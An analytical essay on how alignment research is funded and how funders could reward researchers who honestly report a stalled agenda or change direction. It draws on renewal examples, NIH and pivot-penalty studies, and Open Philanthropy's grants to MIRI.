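# How funders can reward alignment researchers for changing or abandoning a research agenda

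## How alignment research agendas are funded and how they end

AI alignment research is the study of how to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. This definition closely follows *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Nobody knows yet which of today's methods will still work on much more capable systems, so researchers pursue many lines of work at once, and many of these will probably fail. AI companies fund some of the work themselves. Foundations, rich individuals and governments fund much of the rest through grants.

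When a line of work fails, the researcher doing it is usually the first to know, but may be living on a grant won by arguing that it would succeed. Funders would like to learn of the failure early. How grants work now strongly affects whether funders can avoid penalizing, or even reward, researchers who honestly change direction.

A research agenda is a connected set of problems and methods that a researcher or group pursues for years, with a stated reason why success would help. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes internally, because an overseer who can see why a model acts has a better chance of catching deception. AI control researchers look for safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its operators. Agent foundations researchers study the mathematics of idealised agents, hoping to understand such an agent before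 anyone builds one. The stated reason matters as much as the methods, because a group can keep publishing sound papers long after the reason has stopped being convincing.

A pivot is a move by a researcher or group from one agenda to a substantially different one, such as from interpretability to AI control. Switching from one interpretability technique to another doesn't count.

### The grant cycle

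A grant often begins with a call for proposals, such as Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* in 2025, or with a grantmaker who goes looking for someone to fund. The proposal sets out what the researcher will do, why it would help and what it will cost. The Alignment Project, a fund that the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, used a very formal selection process. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their budgets, plans and "theory of change" (the argument for how the work would lead to safer AI), before expert reviewers and a board chose 60.

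After receiving a grant, a researcher does the work, reports on it and, if there is more to do, asks for more money. The funder looks at what the grant produced and decides whether to renew it, which means making a further grant to the same recipient. Some organisations depend on renewals. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an essay based on one person's table of 323 dated events in the field, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for AI control, about $25 million from 2021 to 2023, with money arriving each year. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that in September 2026 Redwood was operating on a $36 million grant from the same funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving.

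The funding cycle gives applicants a reason to promise a lot. The team at Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that opened in 2026, complains that applicants have an incentive "to pitch themselves aggressively", and that this often makes evaluation adversarial. The team is promoting its own platform, but the complaint is plausible. A researcher who has pitched that way has more claims to take back if they later change or abandon the agenda.

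The same few people are also likely to read both the first proposal and the request for renewal. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. A new application can take months. Coefficient Giving aims to decide on career-transition grants within six weeks and on training programmes and similar projects within three months, while the Lightcone team estimates that the average charitable application takes more than six months. Someone who drops an agenda near the end of a grant may go unpaid while waiting for a decision on a new one.

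### Three endings

A stalled agenda has stopped making progress by its authors' own standards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where agent foundations began, started new research directions in 2017. At the end of 2020 it reported limited progress on them and told supporters that its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In 2024 it turned from technical research to communications and policy.

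An agenda is overtaken when it loses its value because the field, the technology or the funder's view has changed, regardless of the quality of the work. An agenda can also lose its value because it succeeded. Reward modelling, which trains one model to predict what people prefer and uses its predictions to train another, began as safety research. It grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard step in making chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* tracks this change through paper counts, which rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A charity that paid for basic work on the method in 2017 would have little reason to do so now, because AI companies do it anyway.

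Sometimes an agenda loses support because the funder's priorities change, even though the research is worth as much as before. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The team worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders left, although nobody had shown that the problem was hopeless. Grant-funded researchers had fared worse in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable arm collapsed. The FTX Future Fund had given AI safety an estimated $32 million in half a year, and some recipients had to return money.

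In practice, an agenda can end for more than one of these reasons. *A genealogy of AI safety* says agent foundations faded because donors lost interest in abstract theory once it became clear that powerful AI would come from large neural networks, which makes it an overtaken agenda. By MIRI's own account, progress was also slow, which makes it partly a stalled one.

The distinction still matters when designing a reward for honesty, because the three endings differ in who knows the reason for them. Everybody can see that a technology has moved on, and a funder hardly needs a grantee to explain the funder's own change of mind. A researcher can hide a stall for a year or more, so paying for candour is mainly useful in that case. In the other two, researchers need a decent way to leave the agenda.

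### Pivots led by evidence, and the other sort

A researcher may pivot because of evidence about the agenda, such as a failed experiment or a simpler method that did better, or because grants, jobs and attention are moving elsewhere. One rough test is whether the researcher would have moved if every agenda had paid the same. Outsiders can seldom apply this test because both kinds of pivot come with similar announcements and hopeful new proposals, and the researcher may not be sure of the answer either.

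Figures for the whole field don't show whether researchers change agendas to follow funding. *A genealogy of AI safety* records grants for AI governance rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. A technical researcher who moved into policy in 2023 could have been following that money, or could have concluded from the release of ChatGPT that governments were about to make important decisions. The essay's data also show that interpretability drew about 37 times the attention that its roughly $1 million in itemised grants would predict. This is only weak evidence against the idea that researchers follow funding, because AI companies employ many interpretability researchers and a table of grants leaves out their salaries.

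A bonus for any change of agenda would reward following fashion as well as honesty, so funders have to base the payment on the evidence behind the change.

### Who pays in late 2026

The best public overview of this funding is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest. Its compiler warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The figures also cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training programmes, so only part of the money goes to alignment research. The table below combines the bulletin's figures with the AI Security Institute's own.

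| Funder | Money for AI safety | How a researcher meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M in public grants in 2025; about $1B expected in 2026 | Finds most grantees itself; also runs open calls |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M in 2025; about $350M expected in 2026 | Advises large donors; occasional calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | None in 2025; about $250M expected in 2026 | No general applications |
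| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M in 2025; about $30M expected in 2026 | Yearly rounds, plus faster grants of up to about $400,000 |
| Alignment Project | Over £27M in its first round | £50,000 to £1M per project; closed to applications |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20M in its first round | Plans four rounds a year |
| Manifund | $6M in 2025; about the same expected in 2026 | Public proposals; answers can come within days |
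| Long-Term Future Fund | Historically about $6M a year; now perhaps $3M | $5,000 to $200,000, mostly for individuals and new projects |

Coefficient Giving provided nearly three quarters of the listed funders' AI safety money in 2025 and accounts for a little over half of what they expected to give in 2026, based on adding up the bulletin's rough figures. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). It is also looking for people to start new organisations, through Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*. *A genealogy of AI safety* shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023, but it counts only grants that could be itemised. Its table lists $335 million for all funders from 2024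 to mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 alone.

The smaller funders matter more to independent researchers. Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, individuals who make grants on their own judgement, and has also run rounds of impact certificates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time recommenders. The Long-Term Future Fund would be the obvious funder for an independent researcher between agendas, but it is in poor shape. It has posted no grant updates since early 2024, and in April 2026 it announced that it was looking for new leadership, as the *AI safety funder bulletin* notes.

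The Alignment Project divided its £27 million among about 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. When the AI Security Institute announced the awards, it promised to open another round in the summer of 2026. The institute now says on the fund's web page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grant schemes. The first grantees therefore have no announced second round in which to seek renewal.

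AI companies also fund outside researchers on a small scale. OpenAI put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, whose other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service.

Much larger sums may follow, but a researcher whose grant runs out this winter can't plan on them. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made "AI resilience" one of its first three programmes, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what its shareholders have promised. A company fund holds shares worth about $74 billion, with no timetable for paying them out. Employees have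 pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company will more than match, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, but their pledges are not legally binding and name no recipients.

All this money also depends on the same few share prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to such a fall. A crash could end many agendas at once, regardless of their merit, as FTX's collapse did on a smaller scale.

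### Salaried and grant-funded researchers

A researcher employed by an AI company who finds that an agenda has stalled can tell a manager and move to another project. The admission may hurt their standing or chances of promotion, but they keep their salary. A researcher on a personal grant makes the same admission to the person who decides whether they will have any income next year. Employees of grant-funded nonprofits are somewhere in between, depending partly on the size of the organization. A large nonprofit has other projects to which it can move people. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured commitments of more than $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A team of three with one funder is hardly more secure than a researcher on a personal grant.

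Salaried researchers give up some freedom for this security. A company can reassign people away from a promising agenda as easily as from a failed one, as the Superalignment team found. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the field needs outside teams to pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap" and that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale. Such work is hard to judge in the short run, and much of it depends on grants.

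Pay widens the difference between grant-funded and company researchers. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun, an interpretability researcher, guessed that one independent researcher with an unusual agenda could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at a company. He thought that both jobs and funding were biased against ambitious research. One reply agreed about jobs but disputed the claim about funding, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker could quickly think of about $40 million in grants for more ambitious work over the past year. Even if the grantmaker is right about the supply of money, a grant-funded researcher whose agenda fails still has to find another grant, and a company salary is the obvious alternative.

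### Arrangements that could make a pivot cheaper

Most of the measured evidence on the following arrangements comes from other sciences. A long unrestricted grant, which the recipient may spend on any work within their mission, lets a researcher change plans without asking permission. Transition money covers the months of retraining between agendas. An exit grant is a final grant that gives a recipient time to find other money or wind down. With a decision milestone, the funder pays once the researcher has documented a decision to continue, change or stop, whether or not the results were positive. A registered prediction is a dated forecast about an agenda, recorded before the evidence arrives, with a rule for settling it. Funders can also pay for a failure report, a public account of what a team tried, what happened and why it stopped. In a retrospective evaluation, a funder reviews what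 past grants achieved and whether the decisions to make them were sound at the time. Retroactive funding pays for finished work according to its judged value, and an impact certificate is a tradable share in any retroactive funding a project later receives.

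## How ordinary grants discourage researchers from reporting a stalled agenda

All of these arrangements try to correct the same fault in ordinary grants, which is that a researcher who admits that an agenda has stalled may do worse than one who keeps quiet. A simple example with invented numbers shows how large a reward for honesty would have to be and how such a reward could go wrong.

### The renewal example

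Suppose a researcher is nearing the end of a grant, and a renewal would be worth $200,000. The agenda has stalled, but nobody else knows yet. If the researcher keeps quiet and writes a hopeful application, they have a 60% chance of renewal, worth $120,000 on average. If they report the stall and propose a new direction, their chance falls to 45%, worth $90,000. The funder may doubt that they can do the new work. It may also hold the failure against them even though the original plan was sensible, a mistake known as outcome bias.

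The funder could make up the difference by offering more than $30,000 for reporting a stalled agenda. But researchers with healthy agendas could claim the reward too. Suppose a healthy agenda has an 80% chance of renewal, worth $160,000. A researcher who falsely reports that it has stalled gets the same 45% chance as others proposing a new direction, plus the reward. If the reward exceeded $70,000, researchers would profit from abandoning work that is going well.

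| Researcher | Value of carrying on | Value of reporting a stall and switching | Reward needed to make switching pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a stalled agenda and could hide it | $120,000 (60%) | $90,000 (45%) | More than $30,000 |
| Has a healthy agenda | $160,000 (80%) | $90,000 (45%) | More than $70,000 |
| Is a weak applicant | $40,000 (20%) | $90,000 (45%) | None |

The gap between $30,000 and $70,000 exists only because the funder can partly tell a healthy agenda from one with a hidden stall. If the funder renewed both 70% of the time, any reward large enough to attract the researcher with the stalled agenda would also attract the researcher with the healthy one.

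A reward of $40,000 would be within the limits. The funder would spend an average of $130,000 on a researcher who reported the stall and $120,000 on one who hid it. The extra $10,000 would get the funder a new direction instead of more work on an agenda the researcher already knows has stalled. Instead of paying cash, the funder could raise the chance of renewal after an honest report from 45% to 65%, which is worth the same $40,000 to the researcher.

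Weak applicants are a harder problem because they can gain from declaring a stall even without a reward. Someone with a 20% chance of renewal gains $50,000 on average if the funder gives them the same 45% chance as everyone else. A smaller reward can't fix this, so the funder also has to check whether the agenda was a serious attempt that really stalled. This is difficult because, as Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) point out in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, a risky project that failed and a poor idea can both end with no publication, patent or product.

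If applicants caught making a false claim get nothing, a funder offering a $40,000 reward would need to catch more than 69% of false claims before weak applicants were better off not making them. The funder would also wrongly reject some honest reports. If it rejected one in ten, the smallest reward that worked would rise from $30,000 to about $43,000.

The example leaves out several reasons why a funder could get an honest report for less than $30,000. A researcher who hides a stall and wins the renewal must face the same funder again later, with even less to show. Some people who took a pay cut to work on AI safety would report it without a reward if their agenda stalled, because they don't want to waste years on it. A researcher with no savings might accept less because the reward doesn't depend on winning the renewal. But a public admission could hurt the researcher with other funders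 and employers.

### Renewals at the National Institutes of Health

The best evidence on whether changing direction hurts a researcher's chances of renewal comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its standard grant for a scientist who runs a laboratory is the R01, and many recipients pay their own salaries out of such grants. When an R01 ends, the scientist can apply to renew it, and a panel of experts scores the application against others.

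Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 of these funding periods from 1980 to 2015 to learn whether scientists who took more risks were less likely to win renewal. One of their four measures of risk was how far a scientist had moved from earlier work. Professional indexers label each biomedical paper with about a dozen subject terms. For each grant, Azoulay and Greenblatt took every pair of terms that appeared together in the resulting papers and calculated the share that were new to that scientist compared with the previous five years. A scientist could score highly by taking up a new technique or laboratory animal, so the measure picks up smaller changes than a move from one agenda to another.

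They then compared scientists of similar age, citation record and past funding, at similarly funded institutions, whose grants the same kind of panel reviewed in the same year. The average renewal rate was 45.2%. The tenth of grants with the most pivoting had a renewal rate 6.9 percentage points lower than the tenth with the least, a relative drop of 15.2%. Scientists who pivoted least had a renewal rate 4.1 points above the middle group's, while those who pivoted most were 2.8 points below it, so NIH panels may have favoured continuity more than they punished change.

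These figures don't prove that pivoting caused the lower renewal rate, as Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge. Scientists weren't randomly assigned to pivot, and some probably changed direction because the original project was going badly. They could have lost the renewal because of those poor results, whatever they did next. The gap remained when Azoulay and Greenblatt compared scientists with similar numbers and quality of publications, but that comparison is flawed because a pivot can itself reduce the number of papers a scientist publishes.

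Some of the scientists without renewals never applied for one, but Azoulay and Greenblatt think most did. In 2015 the NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications, and 35.9% of the grants in their data for that year were renewed. If many scientists hadn't applied, the share of grants renewed should have been well below the success rate of applications.

The study also leaves out grants that produced no papers. This is a worse problem for anyone interested in stalled agendas, because such grants include the projects that failed completely.

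Azoulay and Greenblatt found that scientists who proposed a change of direction, were funded to make it and then made it still had a lower renewal rate. They compared grants whose original proposals already departed from the scientist's earlier work with grants whose proposals stayed close to it. The gap in renewal rates was about the same size in both groups, which suggests that panels weren't just punishing scientists for breaking their promises. Permission to change direction may not protect a researcher at the next renewal.

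Grants that used combinations of ideas new to biomedicine as a whole had a higher renewal rate. Panels seem to have liked new ideas but been less keen on scientists working on topics new to those scientists. On most measures of risk, the penalty was larger for scientists on their first R01. This could matter a lot in alignment, where several of the smaller funders give mainly to individuals and new projects.

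On a $200,000 renewal, a researcher would lose $13,800 on average from a drop of 6.9 points, a little under half the $30,000 loss in the renewal example. This is only a rough guide to what alignment researchers would lose by reporting a stalled agenda. The NIH figure comes from comparing scientists who moved a lot with scientists who hardly moved, and none of them had to announce that their work had stalled. An alignment grantmaker who knows the applicant can also ask what went wrong, which an NIH panel mostly can't do. That could help a researcher with a good explanation, but it could also make the grantmaker more likely to remember the failure.

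### The pivot penalty

Panels might have a good reason for preferring continuity, because researchers often do less successful work after they change fields. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured this in 25.8 million papers. The study compared the mix of journals each paper cited with the mix its author had cited before. An identical mix counted as no pivot, and a mix with no overlap counted as the largest possible pivot. High-impact papers were those among the 5% most cited in their field and year.

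Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of papers with the largest. They call this decline the pivot penalty. It held across fields and career stages, and among papers with and without grant funding. It also appeared in research on COVID-19, an area that many scientists entered quickly and where the world badly needed results.

The gap between 7.4% and 2.2% exaggerates how much an individual researcher's chance of producing important work would fall if they pivoted. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the penalty was much smaller, so much of the gap comes from differences between people who make large pivots and people who don't.

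Even within one person's career, a pivot might follow a run of bad luck or bad results. To address this, Hill and colleagues studied retractions. When a journal retracts a paper because its findings are unreliable, researchers who were building on it have a reason to change direction that usually has little to do with their own ability. These researchers then pivoted more than similar researchers did and produced fewer high-impact papers. Of all the evidence, this comes closest to the situation of an alignment researcher whose agenda has collapsed.

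Some of the lost impact could come from the retraction rather than the pivot. A retraction makes a researcher's earlier papers less valuable, and colleagues may become more suspicious of the whole topic.

The pivot penalty is also much less useful for deciding whether someone should leave a stalled agenda, because it measures the harm of losing a good one. The retraction study compares researchers who lost their line of work with researchers who kept theirs. An alignment researcher with a stalled agenda has to choose between pivoting and continuing work that has stopped producing results. Pivoting could easily be the better choice, even if the new work is weaker than what an established specialist would do.

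The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of the working-paper version. The evaluator praised the paper's data and broad scope but thought it paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the decline, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field.

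The concerns about benefits and timing matter most for alignment. A pivot can help a whole field even if the person who made it gets few citations, for example by introducing a method that others then use. Early citation counts also miss recognition that comes late. Citations are a poor measure of success in alignment anyway, because a funder wants to know whether the work made AI safer, and a small research area can't produce many citations however useful its results are.

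### Are reviewers unfair, or is the new work weaker?

Reviewers might undervalue researchers who change agendas, or these researchers might do weaker work until they learn the new area. Either would reduce their chance of renewal, but a funder should respond differently to each.

Results from renewed grants can help show whether reviewers judge pivots too harshly or pivoting really does set research back. If reviewers are too harsh, the pivoting researchers who win renewal should do better than the others who win it. The NIH data are mixed. Among renewed grants, those with more pivoting in the earlier period led to more citations in patents, which suggests that panels were turning away valuable work. But the same scientists published fewer papers in the next period, which suggests that changing direction did set their research back.

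Evidence from doctoral admissions fits better with the view that changing discipline really does set researchers back. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 PhD applications to a large American university from 2013 to 2023. These applicants had little reputation or research record to lose by changing discipline. After accounting for grades, test scores and other differences, an average-sized change of discipline was still associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%. If the admissions committees had been rejecting unusually promising outsiders, the students they admitted from other disciplines should have stood out. Instead, those students took longer to graduate, had about as many publications and citations as other students, and were no more likely to have exceptional success.

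Both explanations are probably partly right. It is hard to say how large either effect would be in alignment, where many pivots are much smaller than a move from physics to sociology. A researcher who goes from interpretability to AI control can keep using most of what they know about language models, while someone who goes from agent foundations to experiments on language models has more to learn. I expect the actual setback to differ a lot between these two moves, so a funder shouldn't apply the same discount to every pivot.

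If unfair reviewing is the main problem, the funder can fix it cheaply by changing how it reviews applications. It could ask someone in the new area to assess the proposal, and it could tell reviewers not to count the move as a weakness. Xiang and colleagues found that a recommendation from someone in the new discipline might remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. The estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant on their main measure, but it was significant on two others. For a grant applicant, a short trial project with a researcher in the new area could serve the same purpose.

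If the new work really is weaker at first, a funder that reviewed it more leniently would be funding weaker work without admitting it. The funder would instead have to pay openly for time to learn and wait longer before judging the results. The 45% chance in the renewal example might then be a fair estimate of the new proposal's merit, and the funder would need a separate reward to make reporting a stalled agenda worthwhile. If the 45% came from prejudice against people who change direction, it would be better to raise it.

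### Pivots that follow the money

Besides staying too long in agendas that aren't working, researchers may leave good ones because funders prefer something else. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) argues that when promotion depends on winning grants, academics may reasonably choose fundable work over the work they think is most important. The argument rests partly on its authors' own experience. It applies more strongly to someone who needs a grant to pay the rent.

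*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 matched scientists who had collaborated with researchers in other countries. After tensions rose between the U.S. and China, the first group received 17.5% less U.S. federal funding per year than the second and moved further from their usual topics. Scientists who switched topics lost less money, and among them there was no significant difference in federal funding between the two groups.

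So a pivot can protect a researcher's income when funders turn away from the old topic, although pivoting was also associated with fewer citations in this study. Junior scientists and scientists of Asian descent got no clear benefit from switching, and in the most politically sensitive fields switching was associated with even larger losses. The scientists chose whether to switch, so those who did may already have been better at raising money.

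Money seems to draw researchers to similar topics more easily than to very different ones. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites studies in which funding for chosen topics temporarily drew researchers away from their familiar areas, and its own results suggest that such moves could produce less influential work. Xiang and colleagues cite evidence that scientists tend to avoid large pivots even for a substantial grant. That reluctance isn't very reassuring for alignment, because popular and unpopular agendas often need similar skills, and a researcher can move between them without starting again.

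In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) describes how researchers can fail to report a stalled agenda without being knowingly dishonest. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers often justify a direction by predicting its effect on the future of AI. There are so many possible futures that a researcher can usually find one in which their preferred work helps. Money, prestige or a strong wish to matter can then influence which future they think about. Ngo admits joining OpenAI in large part because of the pull of prestige and power.

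The post uses this argument to explain how work under the name of alignment helped companies build more capable AI, which is a much larger and more disputed claim. Its evidence is mostly recollections and published papers about a few people, nearly all at companies, so it can't show how often grant-funded researchers change agendas for money. But the basic mechanism is plausible, and it means a funder can't find out why a researcher changed agendas just by asking.

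Ngo suggests that people making complicated decisions should say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, then admit when those beliefs prove false or explain why they now rely on different ones. A funder could use such a statement to check a reported stall. The report is easier to believe if the researcher said two years ago that the agenda depended on a method working on larger models, and the method has since failed on them. A move towards an area with less money also deserves more trust than a move towards one where every funder is hiring.

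The same caution applies to the size of the reward. Suppose the researcher in the renewal example can move to a fashionable area where a new proposal has a 70% chance of funding, which makes switching worth $140,000. A researcher with a stalled agenda now gains $20,000 by reporting it, so no reward is necessary. Adding the $40,000 reward that looked safe before would make switching worth $180,000, and a researcher with a healthy agenda worth $160,000 would have a reason to report it as stalled. A funder that pays people to change direction therefore has to reduce the payment, or check the evidence more carefully, when they are moving to the area it currently favors most.

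## How Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have handled stalled agendas

Open Philanthropy's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-documented case of a large funder dealing with alignment research that was going badly. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI four general grants between 2016 and 2020, while MIRI's main research changed direction. MIRI then said publicly that the newer research had largely failed. The funder began with an unusually thorough review and published its reasoning at length, but it explained its later, much larger grants in a few sentences.

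### The 2016 review

In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, mostly on agent foundations. Few outsiders were clearly qualified to judge this work, so Open Philanthropy organised its own review. The review examined five results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might contribute. Four of the results were about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

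Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. These outside reviewers did not see the remaining result, on logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

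The advisors concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had limited potential compared with other work Open Philanthropy could fund. They thought the reviewed output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One paper was a notable exception. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisors also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

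Open Philanthropy was less sure about the agenda's potential than about its progress. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought it could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude. It gave part of the money in recognition of things other than the research under review. MIRI had drawn attention early to the problem of giving AI systems the right values and had brought people into the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

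MIRI was already making a partial pivot. In May 2016 it had announced a second agenda, on designing safe systems descended from then-current machine learning, to pursue alongside agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had seen too little of this work to review it properly. It thought the new agenda might be an improvement, but doubted that MIRI would have much advantage in an area closer to ordinary machine learning, where all but one of its researchers had very little hands-on experience. This is a fair reason to discount a pivot, because it concerns the group's ability to do the new work rather than the change itself.

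The funder saw a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year, because its main doubts would take longer to settle. It was unlikely to keep renewing two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years and listed three things that might justify more money then: a clearer case for the old agenda, impressive results from the new one, or some other new benefit. The third was so broad that it would have been hard for MIRI to clearly fail it.

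### How the grants grew

| Grant to MIRI | Amount | Stated basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for a year | Strong doubts about the research, offset by MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very positive outside review; less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019, increased that November | $2.65 million over two years | Average of a committee's votes |
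| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | Average of a committee's votes |

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017, sooner than it had expected. A machine learning researcher had sent it a very positive review of logical induction, the result that outsiders had not reviewed in 2016. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's work. It was still sceptical because of most of its technical advisors' opinions, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

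A single enthusiastic expert can be a good reason to fund something if the funder is looking for rare, very large successes, because averaging the reviews would hide the disagreement that matters. But a funder who keeps asking experts will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything.

The favourable evidence also concerned logical induction, a product of MIRI's agent foundations work, which was about to become a lower priority. According to MIRI's chief executive (Malo 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*), MIRI moved its main effort in 2017 to new, engineering-heavy research directions. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the renewal don't mention those directions, or any results from the machine learning agenda MIRI had announced the year before.

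The second reason for the increase was Open Philanthropy's growing number of AI safety grants, not MIRI's research. In 2016 it had made few, so it worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. By 2017 it had made several more and was less worried about this.

A committee decided the size of the next two grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors who read material from each organisation, discussed it and voted on how to divide a set budget among several grantees, with the option of saving some of the money. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to get the final amounts. MIRI's share therefore depended partly on the size of the budget and on which other organisations were being considered, so a larger grant didn't necessarily mean that anyone's opinion of its research had improved.

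Open Philanthropy acknowledged that, under its earlier approach, it had struggled to understand these grantees well enough to hold them to account. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. It hoped that a committee would help. For both the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amount. It didn't publish the deeper reassessment planned for 2018 with either grant.

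MIRI (2020) calculated that the last grant, together with the second half of the 2019 grant, would provide $4.38 million a year for two years. That was nearly nine times the 2016 grant and almost three times the yearly amount that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's budget rose from about a quarter to roughly 60%, even though MIRI had also grown.

### MIRI reports that its research has failed

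In December 2019, MIRI described "steady progress" on its 2017 research directions but was disappointed with the concrete results. It announced the $7.7 million grant four months later, and eight months after that it stopped pursuing those directions as its main work. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". The project had tried to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind modern machine learning. Soares could not tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to different experiments.

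The 2016 reviewers had assessed agent foundations, but MIRI was giving up on the directions that came after it, so this announcement doesn't show that the reviewers were right. MIRI continued to publish work on agency and reasoning. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in the same year that MIRI lost hope in its main project. Most of the research was private by default, so outsiders had little chance of noticing that it had stalled, and there is no public record of how much Open Philanthropy saw.

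MIRI also risked less by being honest than the researcher in the renewal example, who has to report the stall while asking for the next grant. MIRI had about a year of Open Philanthropy money still to come. It decided against a formal fundraiser that winter and told donors it would make its case when its plans were more solid. In May 2021 it also announced two gifts of cryptocurrency, about $15.6 million from an anonymous long-time donor and about $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

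These reserves paid for a slow pivot. MIRI scaled back its alignment research from late 2020, spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, and began moving to policy and communications in 2023. In announcing the move, Malo gave two reasons. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and after the release of ChatGPT the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. The announcement included a dissenting note that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Open Philanthropy had raised a similar doubt about MIRI's previous change of direction.

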